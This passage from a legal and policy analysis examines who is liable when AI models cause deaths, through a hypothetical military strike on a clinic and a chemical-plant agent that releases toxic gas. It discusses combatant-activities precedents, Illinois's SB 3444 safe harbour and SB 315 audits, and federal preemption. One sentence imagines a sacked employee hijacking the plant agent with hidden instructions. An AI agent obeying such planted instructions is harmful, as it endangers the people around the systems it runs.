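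The **warning** condition requires the supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about. In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that it lacked confidence that Claude "would function reliably or safely if used to support lethal autonomous warfare" (quoted in Alaska Native News). That is a clear warning about autonomous weapons, but it barely applies to the clinic case, where an officer made the decision. The risk forecasts that four developers must give the Pentagon under their 2025 agreements could also count as warnings if they are specific enough. A developer that has never tested its model on images of hospitals has nothing to disclose, so the condition discourages developers from hiding known faults but gives them little reason to look for unknown ones.

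Applying the three conditions to an AI model requires inference, and *The Dual-Use AI Boom* predicts significant litigation over how they apply. Judging by the Court's examples, the defence looks weak for a lightly adapted commercial model and fairly strong for a feature that the Pentagon demanded.

### Combat as a defence for contractors

The closest precedent for the clinic case is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of some of the 290 dead sued the United States for negligence and the companies behind Aegis for design defects.

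The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. It held that the exception for combatant activities also displaces tort claims against the makers of a warship's weapons, because neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against. The court gave three reasons for the exception. Fear of lawsuits should not make troops hesitate in combat, it makes little sense to compensate only the few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people, and few Americans would want to punish troops for such mistakes. The first and third reasons don't fit a supplier well, since an engineer with months to test a system is not deciding under fire.

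The D.C. Circuit went further in a case about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers and contractors abused detainees. Former detainees and widows sued CACI, which supplied interrogators, and Titan, which supplied interpreters. Two of the three judges dismissed the claims under a rule they called "battle-field preemption". It bars suits over a contractor's part in combatant activities if the contractor was integrated into them and the military kept command authority. Garland (2009), dissenting in *Saleh v. Titan Corp*, objected that nobody claimed the military had ordered the abuse, and that the majority's rule would bar a suit even if the plaintiff had photographs of contractors committing it. The Army court-martialled some of the soldiers, but the contractors' employees faced no criminal charges. One plaintiff received $5,000 from an Army claims programme.

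The Supreme Court rejected this broad rule in 2026. Ten years earlier, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had blown himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army mainly blamed the contractor, Fluor, which had let the man take tools he didn't need and move around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence, and the lower courts dismissed his claims under a rule like the one in *Saleh*.

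In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices revived the suit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. Even in a war zone, state law gives way only where the challenged conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. Thomas quoted Garland's dissent repeatedly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the decision also overrides the tests that the D.C. and Third Circuits had used.

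Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state tort law may not intrude on it. He expected Fluor to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member work on the base, and a jury would then have to judge military policy. The same problem would arise in the clinic case, because the developer's main defence would be that an officer chose to strike.

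### The clinic case after *Hencely*

It is now settled that a developer is not immune merely because its model was used in a war under military command. The majority in *Hencely* did not mention *Koohi*, so it is unclear whether that case still protects weapons makers.

The developer would argue that the two rulings are compatible because the officer's strike was the military's own decision and the people in the clinic, unlike Hencely, were among those the military directed force against. The families would answer that they are challenging how the developer trained and tested the model, which the military did not decide. They could also point out that the airliner was flying through a combat zone and had not identified itself as civilian, while a clinic has a fixed location. The families have the better reading of *Hencely*, although the facts of this case are closer to those of *Koohi*.

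The choice of court could therefore matter a lot. California is in the Ninth Circuit, where federal trial judges must follow *Koohi* unless it clearly can't be reconciled with *Hencely*. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, so the families might sue there. The developer would probably ask to move the case to California.

Whichever court heard the case might have to apply the law of the country where the clinic stood. Alito raised this problem in *Hencely*, where Afghan law might have applied, and the majority replied that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law.

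Because the government is immune, the developer could also have to pay for the military's share of the damages. Alito noted that under South Carolina law, Fluor might owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army shared the blame. In a state that makes each defendant pay only its own share, a jury could assign most of the fault to the military, and the families would never collect the military's share of the damages.

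Foreign victims could once also try to sue under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over certain violations of international law. In 2024 a jury awarded three Abu Ghraib detainees $42 million against CACI under the statute. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* cites that verdict as a reason for AI companies to worry about liability. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that the statute does not support modern human rights claims, and on 28 August an appeals court threw out the verdict, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts. The clinic's families would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

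### Protections by statute or agreement

A supplier does not have to rely on judge-made defences. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*, and some may also ask the government for more protection. The last column of the table is inferred from the terms of each rule.

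| Protection | What it does for the supplier | Use in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | The government covers losses from unusually hazardous risks that the contract defines | Strong, if the contract covers targeting errors |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Limits damages after a terrorist attack, and can create a presumption that the contractor defence applies | None |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Gives a defence for acts that result from obeying an order under the Act | None without such an order |
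| State secrets privilege | Keeps secret evidence out of court, which can end the case | Potentially decisive, but only the government can invoke it |

An indemnity under Public Law 85-804 would be the best result for the developer and the families, because the families keep their claim and the government pays what insurance does not. It requires approval at the level of a department's secretary and does not cover wilful misconduct by the company's senior managers. The Army gave one to the contractor KBR in 2003 for restoring Iraq's oil facilities, and the public learned of it only years later, after soldiers had sued over exposure to a toxic chemical. No such indemnity for a frontier AI developer is publicly known, but the contracts are still largely secret.

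The SAFETY Act covers technologies that prevent or respond to terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security can limit a supplier's liability to an agreed amount of insurance. If it also certifies the product, courts presume that the contractor defence applies unless the supplier deceived the department. The act would not protect the developer of the clinic's model, because a US military strike is not an act of terrorism under the statute. The act could help a developer whose model screens crowds for weapons. Evolv, which sells AI scanners for the entrances of stadiums and schools, has advertised its approval under the act, but it does not build frontier models.

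If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, the company could have argued that Section 707 of the act protected it from liability for harm that resulted from obeying him. It is unclear how far this defence extends to claims by injured third parties. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the section does not oblige the government to reimburse a supplier that has paid such claims. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, and no AI developer is known to have received such an order.

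The state secrets privilege may be the families' biggest obstacle. After an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate *Stark* killed 37 American sailors in 1987, survivors and relatives sued the makers of the ship's automated Phalanx gun. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992) because a trial would have revealed military secrets. The clinic's families would need the satellite images, the prompts and the model's test results, most of which are probably classified. The government does not use the privilege lightly, but it would have reason to do so here, and it had not ruled out using it in *Hencely*.

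### What an "any lawful use" term would change

No reported decision deals with an "any lawful use" term, so its effect on liability is a matter of inference.

Such a term would help the developer if the families argued that nobody should use a language model to pick targets. The Pentagon insisted on making that choice itself, and under *Hencely* a court could treat the choice as the military's own decision. The developer could say that it had given up any right to object and could not see any of the operation.

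A contract term that permits every use would hurt the developer if victims' families argued that the model was badly made. A list of permitted uses isn't a precise design specification, and a term that permits everything is even less of one. By agreeing to that term, the developer also accepted that the military might use the model for targeting, so it would struggle to argue that a targeting error was unforeseeable. A developer whose contract excluded targeting could at least argue that the military had misused its product.

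The result could be different if the Pentagon had asked for a change to the model itself. Suppose the model had a filter that stopped it from labelling a building as a target until someone had checked a list of medical sites. Suppose also that the Pentagon found the filter too slow and ordered the developer to remove it, and the developer warned in writing that hospitals would be at risk. If the families then sued over the missing filter, they would be challenging the very change the government had ordered, and the developer would probably win. Google's reported duty to adjust its safety settings at the government's request could lead to a similar case. The outcome would depend partly on whether the Pentagon had ordered that particular change or had only asked for fewer refusals and left the engineering to Google.

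The word "lawful" adds little protection for either side. If the strike violated the law of war, the Pentagon might have breached its contract with the developer, but the families could not enforce that contract.

### Accountability outside the courts

The military investigates many such strikes itself and decides what to publish. It has not released its report on Minab. The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent and can examine suppliers as well as officers. In a 2022 audit, that office warned that the Army could waste the money for its augmented-reality headset. The inspector general can recommend changes but can't award damages. The secretary of defense can also stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress.

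Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and cut off money. It could also change the law on contractors. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could codify *Hencely* or overrule it, and mentions the law on atomic weapons tests as an example of a statute that protects contractors, which it does by making the United States the defendant instead. Under a similar law for military AI, the clinic's families would have to sue the government, and they would lose unless Congress also waived the government's immunity.

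Courts martial can punish an officer for dereliction of duty or more serious offences, but an honest mistake rarely leads to a court martial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 people administratively but charged nobody with a crime, saying that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital. An officer who trusted a model's mistaken target label would have much the same defence. The developer's engineers could in principle be guilty of assisting a war crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove far more than poor testing.

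The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, and it gives medical buildings special protection. A state that breaks these rules owes reparation under international law, but the victims usually can't enforce that duty themselves. After Kunduz, the United States offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians harmed by US operations. If the Pentagon divided a full year's money among the 120 families in the clinic case, each would get $25,000.

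The families of Flight 655 did better because their government took up their case. The United States had offered compensation soon after the attack, as it emphasised in its pleadings at the International Court of Justice, but Iran sued it in that court in 1989. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, about $250,000 each, without admitting liability. It has never formally apologised, and some of the crew later received medals, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018). The clinic's families could hope for a similar settlement only if their own government pursued the claim. That government could sue in the same court only if the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction, by treaty or otherwise.

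## Immunity in exchange for safety reports

If the chemical plant were in Illinois, the families of the 120 dead could sue the agent's developer for negligence, and a jury would probably decide whether the developer had been careless. Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed in February 2026, could have ended that suit if the developer had published two safety documents. The bill never came to a vote, and OpenAI, which had testified for it, later disowned its central clause. It is still an unusually clear example of a safe harbour for frontier developers, and others have proposed similar exchanges.

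### Who would be protected, and from what

The bill, whose text is on the Illinois General Assembly's website, protects any "developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if its computing cost more than $100 million. Thresholds like these usually spare small companies from regulation, but here they would leave a start-up open to lawsuits that its largest competitors could avoid. Deployers get no protection either, so the families could still sue the chemical company. If it went bankrupt, they could not recover the unpaid damages from the developer.

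The immunity covers "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that comes about in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model does something, "with no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a person did it. Helping a customer to design a nerve agent therefore counts as a critical harm only if the weapon causes harm on that scale.

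The clinic case falls outside the definition, because an officer ordered the strike and the weapon was a conventional one.

### The plant case with 40 deaths and with 120

The toxic gas was not a weapon, so the developer would have to show that the agent acted without meaningful human intervention and that a person who did the same would have committed a crime. The first condition is probably met, because no employee approved the command to open the valve. The second is harder to show. Federal air pollution law makes it a crime to negligently release certain toxic substances and thereby put people in imminent danger of death, so a careless human operator might well be guilty. But a court would have to decide whether software had been careless in the way a person can be, and courts have no established method for doing that.

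The table covers cases in which the developer published its documents and was not reckless. Every row except the last is also limited to cases in which a human operator would have committed a crime.

| Accident at the plant | Critical harm? | Can the families sue the developer for negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dead, 30 seriously injured | No | Yes |
| 40 dead, 60 seriously injured | Yes | No |
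| 120 dead | Yes | No |
| 120 dead, after an employee checked and approved the command | No | Yes |
| 120 dead, after a mistake that a careful operator could also have made | No | Yes |

If a gas leak kills 40 people, the number of serious injuries determines whether the victims keep their claims, and one more such injury could end the claims of all the others. Gas leaks often injure many more people than they kill.

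The threshold also distorts the developer's incentives. Suppose the developer itself must pay all the damages, which are $5 million for each death, and nobody else is hurt. An accident with 40 deaths costs it $200 million and one with 99 deaths costs $495 million, but one with 100 deaths costs it nothing. A safeguard that reduced the toll from 120 to 90 would save 30 lives and raise the developer's bill from nothing to $450 million. Even if no developer would leave out a safeguard for that reason alone, damages are supposed to encourage safeguards, and here they would discourage one.

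The last two rows of the table are just as odd. The developer keeps its immunity if the agent ran unsupervised and did something criminal, but loses it if a person supervised the agent properly or if the agent made an excusable mistake.

### Whether the reports have to be good

To qualify for immunity, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, as saying that this sets the bar "very low". Lior explained that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Developers can also benefit under this standard from not knowing about risks. A developer that sold its agent to chemical plants after finding that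 it misread pressure sensors might be reckless, but one that had never tested the agent on industrial controls probably would not be.

The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol has to give a "high-level summary" of seven subjects:

- how the developer tests for critical harms;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous;
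- its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
- its cybersecurity;
- how it will monitor the model, if it deploys the model itself;
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment.

The transparency report names the model and summarises the test results and what the developer did about the risks it found. The developer may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

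This list sets no standard of quality. A protocol could say that the developer tests each model for one afternoon, uses no outside assessors and may consider a delay if the results are bad. A developer that then tested for one afternoon would meet the condition. A rival that promised six months of tests and skipped the last week could lose its immunity, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible. Because the developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", it could also promise to monitor its agents, stop monitoring them a month after the launch and still be immune.

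No official would review either document. A court would probably be the first to examine them, after a disaster, and it would check whether they covered the required subjects, not whether the tests were adequate. It might refuse immunity if the transparency report was false, reasoning that a false summary is not a summary of the results. But the bill's only express ban on false statements applies to a certificate about agreements with the federal government.

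Developers can avoid the publication rules in several ways, one of which involves that certificate. A developer need not publish anything for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar manner. Developers can be wrong about this, as OpenAI was about the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. A developer with a similar protocol can also avoid the rules if it agrees to be bound by the safety rules under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or if it lets a federal agency evaluate its models on certain terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European code of practice in 2025. The federal agreement must allow evaluations, but the model doesn't have to pass them.

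The bill would also treat a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework but gives them no immunity for doing so. A company could therefore argue that obeying California law, which it already had to do, earned it immunity in Illinois.

OpenAI had already sought something similar in 2025, when it asked California to accept federal agreements in place of state requirements, though that request concerned regulatory compliance and not damages. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that this would replace enforceable state law with such agreements.

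### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Cunningham presented the bill at a hearing on 9 April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". A lobbyist for TechNet, an industry association, warned at the hearing that small companies struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, testified that at least three leading developers had publicly disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices to build biological weapons. The bill would protect developers from liability for harm from such weapons.

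OpenAI told Wired that it supported the bill's approach because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm "while still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people". PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this support as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had until then largely defended itself against restrictive bills.

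Anthropic came out against the bill within a week of the hearing. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, said that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He overstated it, since the bill would not shield reckless developers or cover smaller accidents. Weil, the advocate of strict liability for frontier developers, told Munis that the bill offered near total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement, and called its approach "pretty indefensible". He has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time".

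In mid-May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quoted written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path towards national standards. She added that OpenAI had said nothing about the safe harbour, and that some people had mistaken its silence for an endorsement.

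This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill, which doesn't require any developer to publish anything. Publication is only a condition of the immunity, so without the immunity the bill would impose no safety duty. OpenAI may have wanted the path to national standards more than the shield, and its quoted statements from April don't mention liability. But OpenAI initiated the bill, so it could hardly have overlooked the shield.

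Transformer suggests that the change may have come either from a new appreciation of the stakes or from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sensing the political mood. An OpenAI spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

The Illinois General Assembly's legislative record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the committee deadline was set or extended four times. When the last deadline expired on 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without a vote.

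### What Illinois enacted instead

OpenAI endorsed Illinois Senate Bill 315 in *Intelligence as a Utility*, a company newsletter from May 2026. It praised the bill for focusing on the most capable models and the most serious harms, and for bringing Illinois into line with California and New York. Anthropic also supported the bill.

*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that the bill came out of two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and private talks that included both companies. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had begun with a stricter text that also required plans to protect children from chatbots. Anthropic had also supported that text. Edly-Allen dropped the child-protection requirement after hearing the negotiators' "recommendations and red lines".

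Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

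The law gives developers no immunity in return for safety reports. It creates no new right for injured people to sue, but it expressly preserves their existing rights and remedies, so the plant's families would keep every claim they have now.

SB 3444 and the new law define disasters differently. The new law's threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but its list of autonomous crimes is shorter: cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. It probably doesn't cover an AI that carelessly opens a valve, whereas SB 3444 included crimes of negligence. A broader definition would have given developers more protection under SB 3444 but more duties under the new law.

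The audit requirement is Illinois's main advance over other states. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy influence from industry. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. In Illinois, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, and gets access to unredacted material. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

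An auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a modest framework also makes the audit easier to pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that the company isn't putting its framework into practice. And the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

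The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for OpenAI the share is far smaller. The audits may matter more as evidence in lawsuits. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, but it doesn't bar plaintiffs from demanding them from the developer. If an auditor had found that the developer of the plant's agent was ignoring its own tests, the families' lawyers would want that report first.

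OpenAI has not returned to immunity in its later statements on the subject. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, supports independent audits and asks states to pass matching laws until Congress sets a national standard. He also wants federal testing to prevent harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". That preference is reasonable, since a verdict cannot undo a death. But he does not address the question at the center of the dispute over SB 3444, which was whether a developer that has passed the tests should still be liable when its model kills people.

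### Other exchanges of safety for protection

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It applies only when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use an AI product in their work for a client. If a doctor relied on a model's wrong diagnosis, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which is much like a system card, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of discovering a new one. Unlike the duty in SB 3444, this one continues after release. Lummis reasoned that professionals already have a duty to choose their tools carefully and need this information to do so.

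That reasoning doesn't extend to the plant, where the agent acted alone and the neighbours were nobody's clients.

Under the 2025 drafts of California's SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, the state would have approved private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who volunteered and met them. Depending on the draft, certification gave the developer either a defence against claims for injury and property damage or a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The presumption protects developers much less, because the plant's families could still win by showing that the certifier had never looked at industrial controls.

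Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, hoped other states would copy it, creating a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal", according to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*. Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature has since passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme with "Independent Verification Organizations".

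Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the most detailed proposal of this kind in his 2025 paper on private governance. A government commission would license private regulators, and developers could choose among them. Each regulator would publish standards and audit its developers every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its model, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

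Regulators who compete for customers may compete by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations. This might work if the commission has enough expertise to notice, but a government with that expertise could also regulate the developers directly.

Ball's shield is narrower than SB 3444's because it covers only misuse. If a customer uses a model to make nerve gas and kills 120 people, both could protect the developer, and the families could sue only the poisoner, who is unlikely to have the money to compensate them. But the agent at the plant made its own mistake without anyone misusing it, so its developer could still be sued under Ball's proposal.

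| Proposal | What the developer does | What it gets | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, Illinois | Publishes a protocol and a report, or uses a substitute | Immunity for critical harms | Intent, recklessness | Back in committee without a vote, May 2026 |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Publishes a model card and specification, and keeps them current | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct | Introduced June 2025, not enacted |
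| SB 813, California | Obtains certification from an approved private body | A defence or a presumption of reasonable care, depending on the draft | Products not certified when the injury occurred | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Ball's private governance | Obtains certification and accepts yearly audits | Immunity for misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Academic proposal |
| SB 315, Illinois | Publishes and follows a framework, and pays for yearly audits | No protection from lawsuits | None needed | Signed July 2026 |

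### The case for a safe harbour

A developer that wants to be careful can't know today what the law requires, because a jury may decide that years after the release. A statute could list the duties in advance, but a legislature can pass one without granting immunity, as Illinois has since done with SB 315. A legislature might need to offer immunity to win the industry's consent, and much of the industry did fight SB 315, but the two developers most involved in the talks accepted its duties without immunity.

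A better argument for immunity is that it would encourage disclosure. The parents in *Raine* are using OpenAI's own system cards to prove that it knew of the risks, and every developer's lawyers will have noticed. A company protected from lawsuits can report its test results frankly without that risk. SB 3444 would have done little to encourage such frankness, because it tied immunity to the size of the disaster. A developer writing its report can't know whether a future accident will kill 40 people or 120, and the report would still be evidence against it in a suit over the smaller accident. Even in a suit over the larger one, a frank account of a known danger could help to prove recklessness.

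A legislature that cared mainly about candour could bar safety reports from use in lawsuits instead of giving developers immunity. Congress bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in damages suits, but people can still sue the airline. Under such a rule, the plant's families would keep their claim but could not use the developer's own findings, which might be their best evidence.

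The remaining argument concerns the size of the risk. A single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, insurers have little experience pricing such a risk, and investors dislike unlimited liability. There is also a reasonable economic argument that a shield limited to the largest disasters would weaken deterrence very little, because no developer could pay the full damages anyway.

The threshold in SB 3444 is far too low for that point to apply. At $5 million each, 100 deaths come to $500 million, which OpenAI took in about every nine days at its revenue rate at the end of 2025. The bill would have removed liability for damages that a large developer could easily pay and still had a strong financial reason to prevent. A cap on damages, set near what a developer and its insurers can pay, would also make the risk predictable, and the victims' families would get some compensation.

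## Federal preemption and the rival liability bills

Illinois's SB 3444 stated openly that developers would not be liable, but a federal statute could protect them just as well without mentioning lawsuits. The plant families' claims for negligence and defective design rest on state law. If Congress displaced that law without replacing it, the families would have no claim.

### How a federal statute can end a state lawsuit

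Preemption is express when a federal statute names the kinds of state law it displaces. It is implied when a court concludes from the rest of the statute that state law is displaced, either because Congress left no room for state regulation in that field or because the two laws conflict. They conflict if a company can't obey both, or if the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one.

Congress can displace state regulations without displacing tort law. Officials enforce regulations that set requirements for every developer in advance, while a jury in a tort case decides after an injury whether one developer did enough. Ball's model statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have paused state AI regulation for three years while reinforcing the common law, the judge-made law that includes most of tort.

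Courts sometimes treat tort liability as a form of regulation, because a verdict also puts pressure on companies to change their products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing "requirements" on medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a duty under tort law was such a requirement, and the patient's side lost. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that imposed certain safety rules. The Court held that this phrase did not cover tort claims, so her husband could sue over the lack of a propeller guard.

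Now suppose Congress passed one of these two clauses:

- Clause A: "No state may enforce a law or regulation governing the development of frontier models."
- Clause B: "No state may enforce a requirement governing the development of frontier models."

Under clause A, the suit over the chemical plant would probably survive, as the boating suit did. Under clause B, the developer would argue that a verdict against it for not testing the agent on simulated valves is a state requirement about development, and it would have a good chance of winning. The families could still sue the chemical company, and might save part of their case against the developer by challenging how it marketed the agent. Clause B could therefore shield the developer from the most important claim, even though it doesn't contain the words "liability" or "lawsuit".

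A savings clause lists what a statute leaves in place. If clause B were followed by "Nothing in this Act affects liability at common law", most, but not necessarily all, of the families' suit would again be safe from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Accord sued because the car had no airbag. The federal statute said that meeting federal standards did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The Court still ruled for Honda, 5–4, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have frustrated that plan. A savings clause that only preserves common-law liability therefore does not rule out implied preemption, and a developer might make Honda's argument if a federal regulator had deliberately left it a choice of safety tests.

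That argument has limits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules had also given Mazda a choice of seat belts, but the Court allowed a suit over a lap-only belt because preserving that choice was not an important federal aim. A legislature that wanted to be sure could say that suits may proceed even where a regulator has approved the model or the tests.

### The state laws at stake

The state laws at the centre of the preemption debate do not make developers compensate anyone. California's SB 1047 included provisions on developer liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills dropped those provisions and concentrated on transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

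One of them was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and is close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like Illinois's law, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

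Maximum penalties under these laws range from $1 million to $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. State officials collect them, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives an injured person a new right to sue.

If Congress displaced only these laws, the plant families would keep their suit but might lose some of their evidence, such as the developer's published framework and its reports of earlier accidents. They might also lose an argument, because in many states violating a safety statute helps prove negligence.

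### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The first serious attempt at preemption was a provision in the 2025 budget bill. The version the House passed that May would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems. Ordinary tort claims would probably have survived, because the provision spared general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. But it barred states from singling out AI for burdens, including civil liability, so it would have blocked a state statute that made AI developers strictly liable.

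In the Senate, the provision risked breaking the rule that keeps non-budget matters out of budget bills. The Commerce Committee therefore rewrote it as a condition for states that wanted federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some of the states' broadband funding. A president can't override state law by executive order alone, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order did not change the families' claims.

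It also told White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which became the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 2026. The framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development while letting them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. It also said states should not be allowed to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

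The scope of that last recommendation depends on what "penalise" means. If it means only fines, private suits would continue. If a court read it to cover damages, as the Supreme Court read "requirement" in *Riegel*, the recommendation would broadly shield developers from claims over misuse. It would not affect the original plant case, in which the agent made its own mistake. But if a sacked employee had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, it could defeat the suit, even if the developer had ignored repeated warnings about such attacks. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting could also lose her claim, depending on how Congress treated pending cases.

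A developer can't prevent every crime its customers commit, which is a fair argument for some protection. But negligence law already protects developers that took reasonable precautions, and the framework's wording doesn't exclude careless developers from its protection.

Republicans disagreed on the approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a discussion draft that month, the Trump America AI Act, which would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would preempt certain state AI rules but let states set stronger protections. The law firm thinks the bill's savings clause may leave too much general state law in place to create a truly uniform federal standard.

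### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

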